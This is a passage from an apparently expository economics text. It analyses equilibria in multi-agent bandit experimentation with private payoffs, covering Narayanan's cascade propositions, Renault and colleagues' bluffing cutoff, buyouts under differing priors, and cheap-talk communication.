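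Heidhues and colleagues study a version of the game where agents can send messages. They face the same difficulty in the equilibria where agents treat an early switch as a sign of failure. They assume priors so high that every pull in the exploration phase makes money on average. An agent who pauses then immediately gives up expected earnings, so the agents keep exploring until the date on which they share their results.

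### Existence without the condition

The cascade outcome can still be an equilibrium in the running example if the agents would react differently to an early switch. Suppose an agent who sees an early switch concludes that the arm is good and pulls forever. The agent who paused then learns nothing from watching her. Waiting at date 5 is worth at most 0.009, compared with 0.137 for making the fifth pull, so nobody pauses.

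Renault and colleagues use this threat to construct a simple Nash equilibrium of the game with alternating moves. Each player explores for as long as she would alone and then learns the other's results as a bonus. A player who stops early loses the bonus and gains nothing.

The same argument works when the agents move simultaneously. Before the stopping date, an agent who follows the plan gets at least what she could earn alone, and she also learns the others' results later. If she pauses, she gets at most a lone agent's payoff. At the stopping date, an agent with only failures has a belief below p^a. She sees the others' moves in that period whether or not she pulls, so another pull would lose more than it gains.

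The weak definition of equilibrium permits any belief after an unexpected move, including this one. Cascade equilibria in Narayanan's sense therefore exist for every common prior of at least p^a, with no further condition on patience or payoffs. But the threat requires an odd inference, since the other agents must see an agent make a choice that no successful agent would make and conclude that she has had a success.

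The same threat can support more than one stopping date. In the running example, each agent could also stop after four pulls. An agent with four failures is willing to stop at date 5, since the other agent reveals her results in that period. This equilibrium is worth 0.265 to each agent, slightly more than the one with five pulls, because the agents share their results a period sooner.

### Priors that differ slightly

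Two people rarely start with exactly the same belief, so an existence result limited to equal priors would have little practical interest. Narayanan's second proposition is meant to extend existence to priors that are close together. If the first proposition's condition holds for some common prior, then, apart from exceptional cases, a cascade equilibrium also exists for every set of priors close enough to it.

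With a typical common prior, an agent strictly prefers to make her last pull and strictly prefers to stop in the next period. Her belief after a given number of failures varies continuously with her prior, so a small enough change in the prior preserves both preferences and leaves her stopping date the same. The exceptions are priors that leave her exactly indifferent at one of these two points, where even a tiny change could move the date.

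The proof also mistakenly values the last pull at the average payoff of that pull alone, leaving out what a success would be worth later. In the running example this average is −0.42 before discounting, so by that formula the agent should not make her fifth pull even if she were alone. The continuity argument works equally well with the full value, but it starts from the strategies of the first proposition and so has the same problem with the last pull.

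In the running example, the extension holds over a fairly wide range of priors if the agents react to an early switch by pulling forever. A lone agent makes exactly five pulls if her prior is between about 0.47 and 0.52. For any two priors in this range, both agents are willing to explore until date 6, and each is willing to stop then if she has had only failures. Their priors differ slightly, but they agree on what a pull at date 6 would prove.

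Narayanan points out that the second proposition leaves open whether cascade equilibria exist for a large share of possible priors. When the priors are further apart, agents acting alone would make different numbers of pulls, and a common stopping date is no longer the obvious choice.

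## Agents with different priors: who stops first and who explores longer

Agents with different priors tend to stop one after another in a cascade equilibrium. In Narayanan's model, they all know each other's priors but don't change their own in response. If an optimist knows that her neighbour gives the arm a 40% chance of being good, she treats this as a difference of opinion, not as evidence. Economists rarely model priors this way. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must hold equal beliefs once those beliefs are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), even if they have seen quite different evidence. Open and lasting disagreement between Bayesians therefore requires different priors. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different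 probabilities. Morris (1995, online 2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utility functions but not personal probabilities.

Shared failures leave the ratio of two agents' odds unchanged, because each failure multiplies both agents' odds by 1−π. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 and 0.667, and the optimist's odds remain 2.25 times the sceptic's however many failures they share. A success ends the disagreement by raising both beliefs to 1. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) starts from the standard result that people eventually agree if they see the same endless sequence of signals and are certain how to interpret them. Agents who abandon the risky arm end the sequence early, so they may disagree permanently.

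### How one stop sets off another

With these two priors and the other values of the running example, the sceptic would make three pulls alone and the optimist would make seven. The table shows what happens when they are together and every pull fails.

| Date | Sceptic's belief | Sceptic's move | Optimist's belief | Optimist's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | pulls | 0.600 | pulls |
| 2 | 0.348 | pulls | 0.545 | pulls |
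| 3 | 0.299 | pulls | 0.490 | pulls |
| 4 | 0.254 | stops | 0.434 | pulls |
| 5 | 0.254 | plays safe | 0.239 | stops |
| 6 | 0.123 | plays safe | 0.239 | plays safe |

The optimist's own four failures would have lowered her belief only to 0.381, high enough for three more pulls. But the sceptic's stop at date 4 reveals another three failures, which lower the optimist's belief below the single-agent cutoff of 0.263. She stops at date 5, which reveals her four failures to the sceptic. Both agents are willing to stop on these dates if each would pull forever after seeing the other switch early, the same threat that supports cascade equilibria with a common prior.

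### Does the most optimistic agent stop last?

Narayanan's third proposition states that in any cascade equilibrium, no agent stops later than the most optimistic one. Suppose, for contradiction, that the optimist stops before some other agent, and consider the last pull by whoever stops last. That agent began with a lower prior and has had more failures, so she is now more pessimistic than the optimist. Narayanan argues that neither agent can still influence what the other will do, so each faces the same choice as a lone agent. If the pull is worth making for the pessimist, it is also worth making for the optimist, who therefore should not have stopped.

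But the optimist's situation differs from a lone agent's, as it did at the last pull under a common prior, because she is about to learn the other agent's results. If she pulls at her stopping date, the other agent concludes that she has succeeded, pulls forever and never reveals those results.

When the priors are close, this can reverse the order. Let the priors be 0.357 and 0.350, with the other values as before. Each agent alone would make two pulls. Suppose instead that the optimist is due to stop at date 2 and the sceptic at date 3.

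- At date 2 the optimist has had one failure and believes the arm is good with probability 0.308. Pulling is worth 0.017 to her, because she would have to rely on her own results from then on. Playing safe and watching the sceptic is worth 0.090.
- At date 3 she could pull again, but the sceptic is revealing two results in that same period. A pull would lose her 0.003 on balance, so she waits.
- The sceptic's belief at date 2 is 0.301. The optimist is about to reveal only one result, and a second pull is still worth 0.004 more to the sceptic than waiting. If it fails, she knows of three failures and stops.

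The threat to pull forever deters both agents from pausing in the first period. This is a cascade equilibrium under the weak definition Narayanan uses. The more optimistic agent pulls once and the less optimistic agent pulls twice, so the proposition does not hold in general.

The sceptic does stop first if the priors are far enough apart. Once everyone has stopped, all the agents know about the same failures, and these must be enough to keep the optimist from pulling the arm again. Suppose the optimist in the first pair, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, stopped before the sceptic. The sceptic would make at most three pulls, the number she would make alone, so the optimist would have made at most two. Five failures would leave the optimist's belief at 0.330, well above the cutoff, so the optimist would start exploring again.

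Differences in skill have a similar effect when payoffs are public. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, gave two players the same prior but let one of them get successes from a good arm at a faster rate. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, the faster player is the last to stop exploring, while the slower one free rides. The difference in skill must be large enough for both players to follow simple cutoffs, each exploring above one belief and never below it. With a smaller difference, the faster player is also tempted to free ride for a while.

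### A pessimist who outlasts a more optimistic agent

Among the other agents, even Narayanan does not expect the order of stopping to follow the order of priors. His Example 1 has three agents. Alone, agent 1 would stop after four failures, and agents 2 and 3 would each stop after two, though agent 3 is slightly more pessimistic than agent 2. In the proposed equilibrium, agent 1 makes three pulls, agent 2 makes one and agent 3 makes two. The table shows their moves when every pull fails and how many failures each agent knows about when she moves.

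| Date | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pulls (0) | pulls (0) | pulls (0) |
| 2 | pulls (1) | stops (1) | pulls (1) |
| 3 | pulls (3) | plays safe (1) | stops (3) |
| 4 | stops (6) | plays safe (3) | plays safe (3) |

Agent 2 would pull at date 2 if she were alone, but she stops when other agents can see her actions. They would take her pull as proof of a success and pull forever, so she could no longer infer their results from their actions.

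Agent 3 has a different reason to continue. If she switched at date 2 as well, agent 1 would know of four failures by date 3 and would stop then, after two pulls. By pulling once more, agent 3 hides her first failure for another period and so gets a third result from agent 1, although she waits a period longer. In the appendix, Narayanan values agent 1's results at δ³p[1−(1−π)³]E1 if agent 3 continues and at δ²p[1−(1−π)²]E1 if she stops, where p is agent 3's belief. The first value is larger when the third result adds enough to offset the delay.

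The appendix checks only date 2, but agent 1 might also decline to pull at date 3, because agent 3 is about to reveal two results. The arrangement requires agent 1 to pull at date 3, but also to stop after four failures if alone. Both can hold only if δπ(1−π) < 1−δ. In the running example, δπ(1−π) is 0.144 and 1−δ is 0.1, so no priors would make the arrangement work.

It does work with less patient agents. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the priors of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.57, 0.462 and 0.458. At date 2, agent 2 does better by stopping, which gives 0.159, than by pulling, which gives 0.028. Agent 3 does slightly better by pulling, which gives 0.142, than by stopping, which gives 0.139.

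Agents 2 and 3 can also swap roles without any change in their priors. Agent 3 is then willing to stop after one pull, and agent 2, who is slightly more optimistic, to make two. A cascade equilibrium therefore need not be unique, and the priors alone do not determine who explores more.

In Example 2, agent 2 explores for one period when her prior is 0.462 and the agents play the first equilibrium. When her prior is 0.46 and they play the second, she explores for two periods, although she is more pessimistic. How long she explores depends on how much she expects to learn from the others, as well as on her own belief.

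### Exploring longer so as not to discourage the optimists

In Example 3, a sceptic explores alongside two optimists and makes more pulls than she would alone. On their own, she would make three pulls and each optimist would make five. Under the plan, all three pull for four periods. The sceptic stops at date 5 while the optimists make a fifth pull, and the optimists stop at date 6 if they have had no success.

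By the start of date 4 the sceptic has had three failures and would rather stop. If she does, each optimist, who has had four failures of her own, learns of the sceptic's three and stops at date 5. The sceptic then sees the results of the optimists' eight pulls and can act on them from date 6. If she makes a fourth pull instead, the optimists remain hopeful for one more period, and she sees the results of ten pulls and can act on them from date 7.

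Narayanan chooses the sceptic's prior so that three failures take her only just below the single-agent cutoff, which means that her fourth pull costs her almost nothing. With δ close to 1, the appendix then requires

(1−π)[1−(1−π)^11] > 1−(1−π)^8.

The left side includes the factor 1−π because the sceptic needs the optimists' results only if her own fourth pull fails. The exponent 11 should be 10, since two optimists make five pulls each. With this correction, the condition holds for π below about 0.115 instead of 0.137. If successes are more common than that, eight pulls already reveal most good arms, and two more are not worth waiting for.

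The optimists' fifth pull is more of a problem. Narayanan again treats it as a lone agent's choice, although the sceptic is revealing four results in the same period and the other optimist will reveal five in the next. For any given π, optimists who are patient enough would skip the fifth pull, so δ cannot be as close to 1 as the appendix requires. The example works only if π is small compared with 1−δ.

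Some values meet all these conditions. With δ at 0.9, π at 0.01, equal stakes, and priors of 0.491 for the optimists and 0.4855 for the sceptic, the agents make the intended choices in the cases the appendix examines. The sceptic gets 0.0329 from continuing at date 4 and 0.0299 from stopping. The optimists' fifth pull is barely worth making. The effect is therefore possible, but in this example the priors are very close together and successes on a good arm are rare.

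A sceptic can have the same motive when results are public. Bonomi (2023), in *The Disagreement Dividend*, studied two co-workers who disagree about how productive a project is and benefit from each other's output. The optimist works harder beside a sceptic than beside another optimist, because an early success would persuade the sceptic to join in. The sceptic may work less to preserve the optimist's enthusiasm, because she cannot hide bad results and can only produce fewer results overall. In Narayanan's example, where results are private, the sceptic instead hides her failures by continuing to pull.

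### How long the most optimistic agent explores

Under Proposition 4, if the most optimistic agent in one group has a higher prior than the most optimistic agent in another, she explores at least as long as the other does. Narayanan reasons that she is the last in her group to stop and that the last agent faces the same choice as a lone one, so she stops when she would if she were alone. A lone agent explores longer if she is more optimistic.

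Example 1 contradicts the last step of that argument. Agent 1 would make four pulls alone but makes only three with others present. Although she has a lone agent's incentives once she is the last to explore, she stops earlier because by then she has also learned of three failures by the others.

The proposition itself also fails. In the running example, an optimist with a prior of 0.6 makes six pulls when paired with a sceptic with a prior of 0.3, who stops after one. A slightly more optimistic agent, with a prior of 0.61, makes only four pulls when paired with a sceptic at 0.4, who makes three pulls and reveals three failures. Both optimists stop once they know of seven failures, but fewer of those failures are the second optimist's own. When the others have already stopped, a higher prior raises the total number of failures it takes to stop an agent, whoever had them.

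According to Proposition 6, the most optimistic agent never explores longer than she would alone. This claim is much more secure if she really is the last to explore, because what the others have revealed can only have made her more pessimistic and nobody is left for her to encourage. If another agent is due to stop on the same date, however, the bound depends on how that agent would interpret an early switch. The corresponding bound for agents with a common prior (Proposition 5) has the same dependence.

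### Buying out the others

Agents who disagree about the value of the arm have a reason to trade. Narayanan adds a stage before exploration in which they can write enforceable contracts and sell their payoff streams, meaning everything their own pulls will earn. Proposition 7 states that if one agent is more optimistic than all the others and the agents write a contract, she ends up owning every stream. She then explores as a planner with her prior would, because she sees all the results and bears all the losses.

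Any fixed plan of exploration has a higher expected payoff for an owner who thinks a good arm is more likely. A more optimistic owner could copy a less optimistic owner's plan and expect to earn more from it, so she would pay more for the whole set of streams. The most optimistic owner can therefore outbid everybody else.

In the pair with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the optimist expects 0.380 per period from the cascade equilibrium in the first table. She would expect 0.797 from owning both streams, so she would pay up to 0.417 for the sceptic's stream, which the sceptic expects to yield only 0.160 if he keeps it. The optimist would not sell her own stream, because she values it at 0.380 and the sceptic would pay at most 0.162.

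Most of this gain comes from the agents' disagreement. The optimist believes the sceptic's stream is worth 0.375 even without a contract. Better exploration under a single owner adds only 0.042. The other 0.215 is the difference between the two agents' valuations of the same stream, and only one of them can be right.

Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, also found that differing priors favour a single owner with all the income and control, for a somewhat different reason. People value control because they think their own decisions are better than other people's, and those who have control also value a project's income more highly.

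Proposition 7 rests on strong assumptions about money. Agents can sell their payoff streams but cannot otherwise bet on whether the arm is good. Narayanan rules out these other bets because agents who disagree might accept bets of unlimited size. But selling a stream is also a bet on the arm, since the seller takes a fixed sum and the buyer profits if the arm is good. If the agents could bet freely, they could act on most of their disagreement without selling any streams.

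Narayanan also assumes that each agent can borrow up to the value she expects to earn, and suggests that a financial institution could verify the information behind her prior. But if her optimism is only a difference of opinion, there would be no information to verify. *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints* (Simsek, 2013) studies optimists who have to borrow from pessimists and offer the asset itself as security. The pessimists are reluctant to lend because they think the asset is worth less than the optimists do. An optimist with little money of her own might therefore be unable to outbid the others.

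The proposition shows what follows if the agents reach an agreement, but not that they will reach one. In a group of three or more, an agent who refuses to sell can still watch what the buyer does with the other streams. She would want to be paid for giving up that free information, which makes a complete buyout more expensive.

Narayanan reads the result as an explanation of why established firms buy start-ups. Firms research a new technology before developing it, and the research gives them different signals of its value. If the most established firm does the best research and gets the most optimistic signal, it buys out the rest.

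This reading fits the model poorly, because differences in research are differences in information. Aumann gives an example of how such differences can stop causing disagreement. Two people who know nothing about a coin each toss it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, both move to 1/2. Similarly, a start-up that knew an established firm's optimism came from better research would become more optimistic itself and ask for a higher price. The disagreement in Proposition 7 persists only if the firms would still disagree after pooling everything they know.

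Narayanan points out that well-known theorems rule out trade in many standard settings where people share a prior, and presents differing priors as a way around them. Yet a buyout can create value in this model even with a common prior. In the running example, the cascade equilibrium is worth less to each agent than the planner's outcome, so a single owner of both streams could pay each agent more than she would otherwise earn. A common prior gives no reason for one agent rather than another to be the buyer. With differing priors, the buyer is the most optimistic firm, which need not be the largest or the best informed. A firm that does good research into a bad technology should become more pessimistic, and in this model it would sell.

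## How agents read an unexpected move, and how much exploration results

Without a buyout, each agent decides for herself how long to explore. According to Narayanan's Proposition 5, agents with a common prior never explore longer in a cascade equilibrium than they would alone. To prove this, Narayanan considers an agent's last pull before the latest stopping date. By then the other agents either have stopped or are making their own last pulls. Narayanan concludes that they cannot respond to what she does, so she chooses as she would alone and will not pull once her belief is below the single-agent cutoff.

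The other agents move again one period later, when those still exploring are due to reveal their results. If they would withhold those results from an agent who stops early, her last pull gives her information that a lone agent could not get, so she may make pulls that a lone agent would refuse.

### Exploring longer under a threat

Renault and colleagues use this incentive in a family of Nash equilibria for their game, in which two players take turns to move. Let N* be the number of pulls a lone player would make before giving up, which is five in the running example. In the simplest equilibrium, σ0, which was described above, each player makes N* pulls before revealing her results, and if one stops early, the other pulls forever. The equilibrium σn is the same, except that each player makes n more pulls. She accepts the expected losses from the extra pulls because she then learns the results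 of the other player's N*+n pulls.

A player who intends to quit early does best to quit after N* pulls, just before the pulls that a lone player would avoid. Quitting at that point is worth 0. Let p be her belief after N* failures. Renault and colleagues (2025) show that σn is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

(1−δ^n)[pE1 − (1−p)E0] + δ^n pE1{1 − (1−π)^n + δ(1−π)^n[1 − (1−π)^(N*+n)]} ≥ 0.

The expression starts with the expected loss on the n extra pulls. Inside the braces, 1−(1−π)^n is the chance that at least one of these pulls succeeds if the arm is good. The rest covers the case where only the other player has succeeded, which she learns one period later.

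The condition applies to the player who moves first in each period. The other player gets the news sooner and has less reason to quit. In Narayanan's game, agents move simultaneously and all wait as long for the news as the first player does here, so the same condition applies. The table shows the condition's results for the running example.

| Pulls planned by each agent | Value of staying after five failures |
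|---|---|
| 5 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.112 |
| 7 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.020 |
| 9 | −0.027 |

The threat can therefore sustain up to eight pulls by each agent, or sixteen in total. A planner would stop after eight in Narayanan's game and after seven when players take turns. Under the longest arrangement, each agent's expected payoff is about 0.206 per period, hardly more than she would get alone.

The excess can be larger for other values. Renault and colleagues (2025) consider a prior exactly at the single-agent cutoff, where a lone player pulls once. If successes are rare enough and the players patient enough, each can make any number of pulls in equilibrium, and together they can make about 2.3 times as many as the planner would want. With more optimistic priors, a player's belief before her last pull can fall to about 37% of the cutoff at which she would stop if she were alone.

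Narayanan's weak definition of equilibrium permits this threat, so the outcome with eight pulls each is a cascade equilibrium and Proposition 5 is false as stated. Proposition 6, which sets the same limit for the most optimistic agent, is also false. With unequal priors of 0.51 and 0.50, each agent would still make five pulls alone, but the threat would sustain eight pulls each.

Both limits hold for the last agent still exploring, because nobody has results to withhold from her. They also hold in the running example if the agents read an early switch as a sign of failure. Suppose that both plan at least six pulls and one of them skips her last. If the other has had no success, she knows of at least eleven failures, at least six of her own and at least five that she infers from the switch. After that many failures, another pull would not be worth making even if it were certain to reveal the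 arm's quality, so she continues only if she has had a success. The agent who skipped learns everything she would have learned anyway, and avoids a pull that was not worth making.

### Could a safe choice be a sign of success?

The threat depends on the inference that a player who chose the safe arm had succeeded. This inference is odd because the safe arm is strictly worse than the risky one for a player who has had a success. She gives up E1 on average whenever she plays safe, whatever anybody else does.

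Sequential equilibrium rules out this inference for a player who has never pulled, so σ0 is not a sequential equilibrium. Once she has pulled, the definition permits the inference, because it does not restrict which players make the small mistakes it allows for. If players who have succeeded choose the safe arm by accident far more often than players who have pulled and failed, an unexpected safe choice is evidence of success, however rare all such accidents become.

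Renault and colleagues (2025) use mistakes of this kind to build a pure sequential equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. One player explores for N* periods, while the other chooses when to join in. In the running example, the second player does best by starting at once, so each makes five pulls and then reveals the results.

Heidhues and colleagues had used the same device, which they called "punishment via beliefs", in their version of the game with messages. They conceded that one may not find the beliefs it requires "fully convincing", so they also looked for equilibria with pessimistic beliefs. In these equilibria, when one player unexpectedly switches to the safe arm, the other, if still unsure about the risky arm, must assume that all of the first player's pulls have failed.

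Renault and colleagues extend this idea in their definition of reasonable beliefs, which has two rules:

- When a player chooses the safe arm, the other concludes that all of her pulls so far have failed.
- If she goes back to the risky arm on her next turn, the other learns nothing from that move.

The second rule is a further requirement, without which the other player could read her return to the risky arm as a sign that she had succeeded after all and had chosen the safe arm by mistake. Her later pulls may still be informative, because she could have succeeded in the meantime.

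Other standard ways of narrowing down equilibria imply the same beliefs. Under the intuitive criterion, which economists use for games where one side's action may reveal what it knows, an observer who sees a surprising move rules out anyone who could only lose by it, as long as someone else might have gained. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium assumes that players make mistakes that lower their payoff a lot far less often than mistakes that lower it a little. Because game theorists defined several of these concepts for finite games, Renault and colleagues make the formal comparison only for versions of their game that end after a fixed number of periods.

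For any given strategies, exactly one system of beliefs is both reasonable and consistent with them. An equilibrium with reasonable beliefs always exists. Renault and colleagues prove this by removing the safe arm for players who have had a success. The altered game has a sequential equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game because successful players would never want to use the safe arm.

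### What a bluff is worth

When beliefs must be reasonable, players can no longer punish an early stop by pretending to think that it signals success. But a player with only failures can now influence her opponent in another way, by pulling once more to look like someone who has succeeded.

Suppose one player has just pulled the risky arm and failed, and the second player has then chosen the safe arm. In equilibrium the first player should also play safe, which would end exploration. Only a player who had succeeded would pull at this point, so if she pulls anyway, the second player becomes certain that the risky arm is good and pulls too. If her unexpected pull fails, she plays safe on her next turn. The second player then realises that she was bluffing and continues only if the pull she induced succeeded. If it did, she sees the second player continue and joins in one period later.

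Her expected payoff from the bluff is

(1−δ)[pE1 − (1−p)E0] + δpπE1 + δ²p(1−π)πE1.

The last part is the value of the other player's pull. It counts only if her own pull fails, and the extra factor δ reflects the delay before she finds out. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the encouragement cutoff:

p̂ = (1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ)(E1+E0) + δπE1(1+δ(1−π))].

In the running example, the bluff is worth 0.026 after five known failures and 0.006 after six, but −0.012 after seven. The table compares this cutoff with the other cutoffs in the turn-taking game.

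| Cutoff | Belief | Failures to fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent cutoff p^a (p* in their notation) | 0.263 | 5 |
| Encouragement cutoff p̂ | 0.196 | 7 |
| Planner's cutoff (p**) | 0.176 | 7 |
| Lower bound on all cutoffs | 0.091 | 11 |

The encouragement cutoff is close to the planner's because a bluffer makes one pull and gets the results of two, while a planner makes one pull and counts its benefit to two people. Renault and colleagues prove that p̂ is always above the planner's cutoff, but by less than the drop in belief that two failures would cause.

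The proof uses a case in which two players each pull once and then immediately share their results. In the running example, this arrangement is worth exactly 0 at a belief of 0.191. A planner could arrange it, so the planner's cutoff cannot be higher than 0.191. The bluffer gets her news later, so she needs a higher belief. Algebra then shows that the gap is always smaller than two failures.

This incentive resembles the encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris found. That effect cannot arise when payoffs are public and successes are conclusive, but when payoffs are hidden, a player who has had no success can still encourage others if they think she may have had one.

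### How much the players explore

Hiding payoffs never reduces exploration. For all but exceptional priors, the players make exactly N* pulls of a bad arm when payoffs are public. Renault and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that the players make at least N* pulls in every Nash equilibrium when payoffs are private. The total may equal N*, so in the abstract of the version forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, Renault and colleagues call exploration "always weakly higher" with private outcomes.

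The proof compares a player's belief with the one she would hold if she knew that every pull so far had failed. Her actual belief cannot be lower, since some of the other player's pulls may have succeeded. If the players have made fewer than N* pulls, even the more pessimistic belief is above the single-agent cutoff. Exploration cannot end at that point, because either player would rather keep exploring alone than stop.

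Theorem 1 also states that the players eventually abandon a bad arm. This requires ruling out the possibility that two unlucky players each take the other's persistence as a sign of success and continue indefinitely. Suppose there were a positive chance that both would pull a bad arm forever. After enough periods, each player would be almost sure that the other would continue whatever the results, so she would learn almost nothing from seeing the other continue. Her own failures would keep mounting, and her belief that the arm was good would fall towards zero until she stopped. The players also cannot switch back and forth between the arms forever, because after enough pulls, a single safe choice reveals so many failures that neither player would ever pull the risky arm again.

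Theorem 2 shows that in equilibria with reasonable beliefs, no player ever pulls when her belief is below p̂. It also shows that in these equilibria, if the prior is above the single-agent cutoff, there is some chance that the players' final beliefs are at or below p̂.

To see why exploration must sometimes go that far, suppose it always ended at higher beliefs. There would be a last pull, after which both players were supposed to play safe. But the player who made it could pull again on her next turn, and the other player would think she had succeeded. Her belief would be above p̂, so the bluff would be worth making, and the supposed last pull could not have been the last.

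The other half of the theorem needs a longer argument, because a player whose belief is below p̂ might hope to induce a series of pulls. Renault and colleagues show that bluffing repeatedly would not be worthwhile even if she knew in advance how long the other player would keep responding. Each further bluff is worth less, since her own failures lower her belief, and by stopping she would also find out what the other player has learned. So if the first bluff is not worthwhile, a longer series cannot be either.

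Theorem 3 uses these results to bound the number of pulls in pure equilibria. Let N** be the number of failures after which the planner would stop. If the prior is above the single-agent cutoff and the arm is bad, the players together pull it between N**−2 and 2N** times.

The lower limit holds because the known failures must bring the final belief down to p̂, which is within two failures of the planner's cutoff. The argument for the upper limit covers the case where the arm is bad and nobody randomises. The other player's moves then never give a player good news, so her belief is no higher than her own failures alone would make it. It falls below p̂ after at most N** failures of her own, and she then stops. Two players can therefore make at most 2N** pulls in total. Renault and colleagues expect the upper limit to grow in proportion to the number of players.

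If a pure equilibrium exists with the cutoffs of the running example, it would involve between seven and fourteen pulls of a bad arm, compared with five under public payoffs and seven under the planner. Hidden payoffs would then remove the shortage of exploration and might replace it with an excess.

### When each player can follow her own belief

In the simplest candidate equilibrium, each player pulls whenever her belief is at least p̂. Both players then explore for N̂ periods, the number of failures it takes to bring one player's belief below p̂. They learn nothing from each other until they reveal their results.

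The difficulty is again the last pull. Here the second player makes it, and the other player is about to reveal N̂ results whether or not she pulls. She is therefore willing to pull only if her belief reaches the higher cutoff given earlier, which Renault and colleagues write p*_n when the other player is about to reveal n results. Theorem 4 states that the candidate is an equilibrium with reasonable beliefs exactly when her belief before that pull is at least p*_n, with n equal to N̂.

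The running example fails this test. Before her seventh pull, the second player's belief is 0.208, but it would have to be at least 0.421.

Less patient players can explore more than a planner would. Suppose δ is 0.5, π is 0.1, the stakes are equal and the prior is 0.593. The encouragement cutoff is 0.466, and a player's belief falls below it after five failures. Before her fifth pull, the second player believes the arm is good with probability 0.489, just above the required 0.486. Each player therefore makes five pulls, as she would alone. If the arm is bad, they make ten pulls in total, while a planner would stop after six. They explore too much because neither can see that the other's pulls are also failing.

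Theorem 5 shows that the total number of pulls can come arbitrarily close to its limit of twice the planner's number. The proof keeps δ at one half and makes successes ever rarer. When δ is that low and successes are rare, the information from each pull has little value, so three beliefs move close together: p̂, the planner's cutoff, and the belief at which a pull breaks even immediately. Each player then makes nearly as many pulls on her own as the planner would want from both.

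### When the players have to randomise

For some priors, no pure equilibrium has reasonable beliefs. Consider a prior so low that one failure brings a player below the single-agent cutoff but not below p̂. The first player has pulled once and failed, and the other has played safe. A pure equilibrium has to specify whether she pulls again:

- If it has her stop, a second pull would look like proof of success and induce the other player to pull. Her belief is above p̂, so she would bluff.
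- If it has her pull, the pull reveals nothing. The other player stays out, and she is left making a pull that is not worth its cost to someone exploring alone.

Proposition 3 uses this argument to rule out pure equilibria for a range of priors, about 0.234 to 0.291 in the running example. The example's own prior of 0.5 is outside this range, but the result still applies indirectly. After both players choose the safe arm in succession, each knows that all pulls so far have failed, and the game restarts with a lower prior. Renault and colleagues use such restarts in their proofs. An equilibrium must specify optimal moves after every possible history, including one where five pulls fail and both players then play safe. The game would then restart with a prior of 0.247, for which no pure equilibrium exists. The running example therefore has no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs, and the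 range of seven to fourteen pulls does not apply to it.

Randomising only in situations that never arise would not save a cascade in which both players make the same number of pulls:

- **Three pulls each, or fewer.** Once the results are out, the players know of at most six failures, and their belief is at least 0.208. The player who pulled last gains by bluffing.
- **Four pulls each, or more.** The second player gains by skipping her last pull. The other player then knows of at least seven failures, so she must stop unless she has had a success, and the second player learns her results anyway. With four pulls planned, the second player's belief before the last one is 0.339, but she would need 0.365.

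Agents face the same two temptations when they move simultaneously, as in Narayanan's game. After each has failed three times, an agent gets 0.149 by stopping at date 4 as planned and 0.168 by pulling again to pass for successful. If the agents plan four or more pulls, each does better to wait than to make the last one. So in the running example, cascades with a common stopping date depend on the strange inference that an agent who chose the safe arm had succeeded.

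Renault and colleagues prove their theorems only for two players who take turns. They expect the main conclusions to hold if either assumption were relaxed, though the arguments would be much less transparent. If the players moved simultaneously, a bluffer would wait one period longer for news, which would raise the encouragement cutoff in the running example from 0.196 to about 0.201. Separate periods matter more, because in continuous time players could switch between the arms for an instant and use the switches to signal their results without losing any payoff.

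An equilibrium with randomising shows how the bluff works when the other player anticipates it. Keep the other values of the running example but let the prior be 0.27, so that a lone player would pull once. The first player pulls, while the second plays safe. If the pull fails, the first player pulls again with probability of about 0.27. The second player cannot tell whether this is a bluff, and responds with a pull about 45% of the time. These probabilities leave each player indifferent between the two arms. (The 2025 version has a higher probability for the first player's bluff, because it overlooks that a second pull is itself partial evidence of an earlier success.)

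If the arm is bad, the players make one pull with probability 0.73, two with probability 0.15 and three with probability 0.12. The planner would want three. With public payoffs the players would make only one pull, so hiding payoffs increases exploration here, but it usually adds no pulls. Theorem 3's guarantee that players explore nearly enough does not cover equilibria like this one.

In the running example, where the prior is 0.5, the theorems allow a wide range of exploration. In any equilibrium with reasonable beliefs, the players make at least five pulls of a bad arm and have some chance of making seven or more. Renault and colleagues do not say how large that chance is, and they consider a complete description of these equilibria out of reach.

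## Letting the agents talk

So far the agents could learn about each other's results only by watching each other's moves, but a diner can also ask her neighbour whether the food was good. Heidhues and colleagues allow for this in their model with hidden payoffs, where each agent sends the other a message at the start of each period, before choosing an arm. Sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can check whether it is true, so economists call these messages cheap talk. In the 2012 working paper a message can be any number between 0 and 1. In the published version, Heidhues and colleagues show that two possible messages are enough, such as "I have had a success" and "I have not".

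### Why the agents can be honest

An agent who has had a success knows that the arm is good and will pull it forever. Nothing the other agent does or believes can change her payoff, so she loses nothing by reporting the success.

An agent who has had only failures gains nothing by claiming a success to make the other agent explore more. If the other agent believes the lie, he becomes certain that the arm is good and pulls it forever, whatever his results. He then has nothing more to report, so the liar can no longer learn anything from him.

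If the agents report their payoffs honestly after every pull, they are in effect playing the game with public payoffs. Heidhues and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of that game has a counterpart with hidden payoffs and messages, in which each sequence of pulls and results is equally likely. Hiding payoffs therefore does no harm if the agents can talk. But immediate honesty also brings back free riding, so the agents again explore too little.

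### Holding back the results

The agents can do better by agreeing to talk later. The main theorem of Heidhues and colleagues shows that the planner's best symmetric plan, in which both agents pull or neither does, can be a sequential equilibrium if the prior is optimistic enough and the success probability π is not too high. With public payoffs, no equilibrium achieves this plan if it requires at least two more pulls than a lone agent would make.

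In the 2012 version, two agents need only the condition on the prior. A prior at which a pull breaks even on its immediate payoff is always high enough. In the running example that belief is 0.5, which is also the prior, so the theorem applies. The equilibrium works as follows:

1. At dates 1 to 4 both agents pull, whatever their results, and their messages contain no information.
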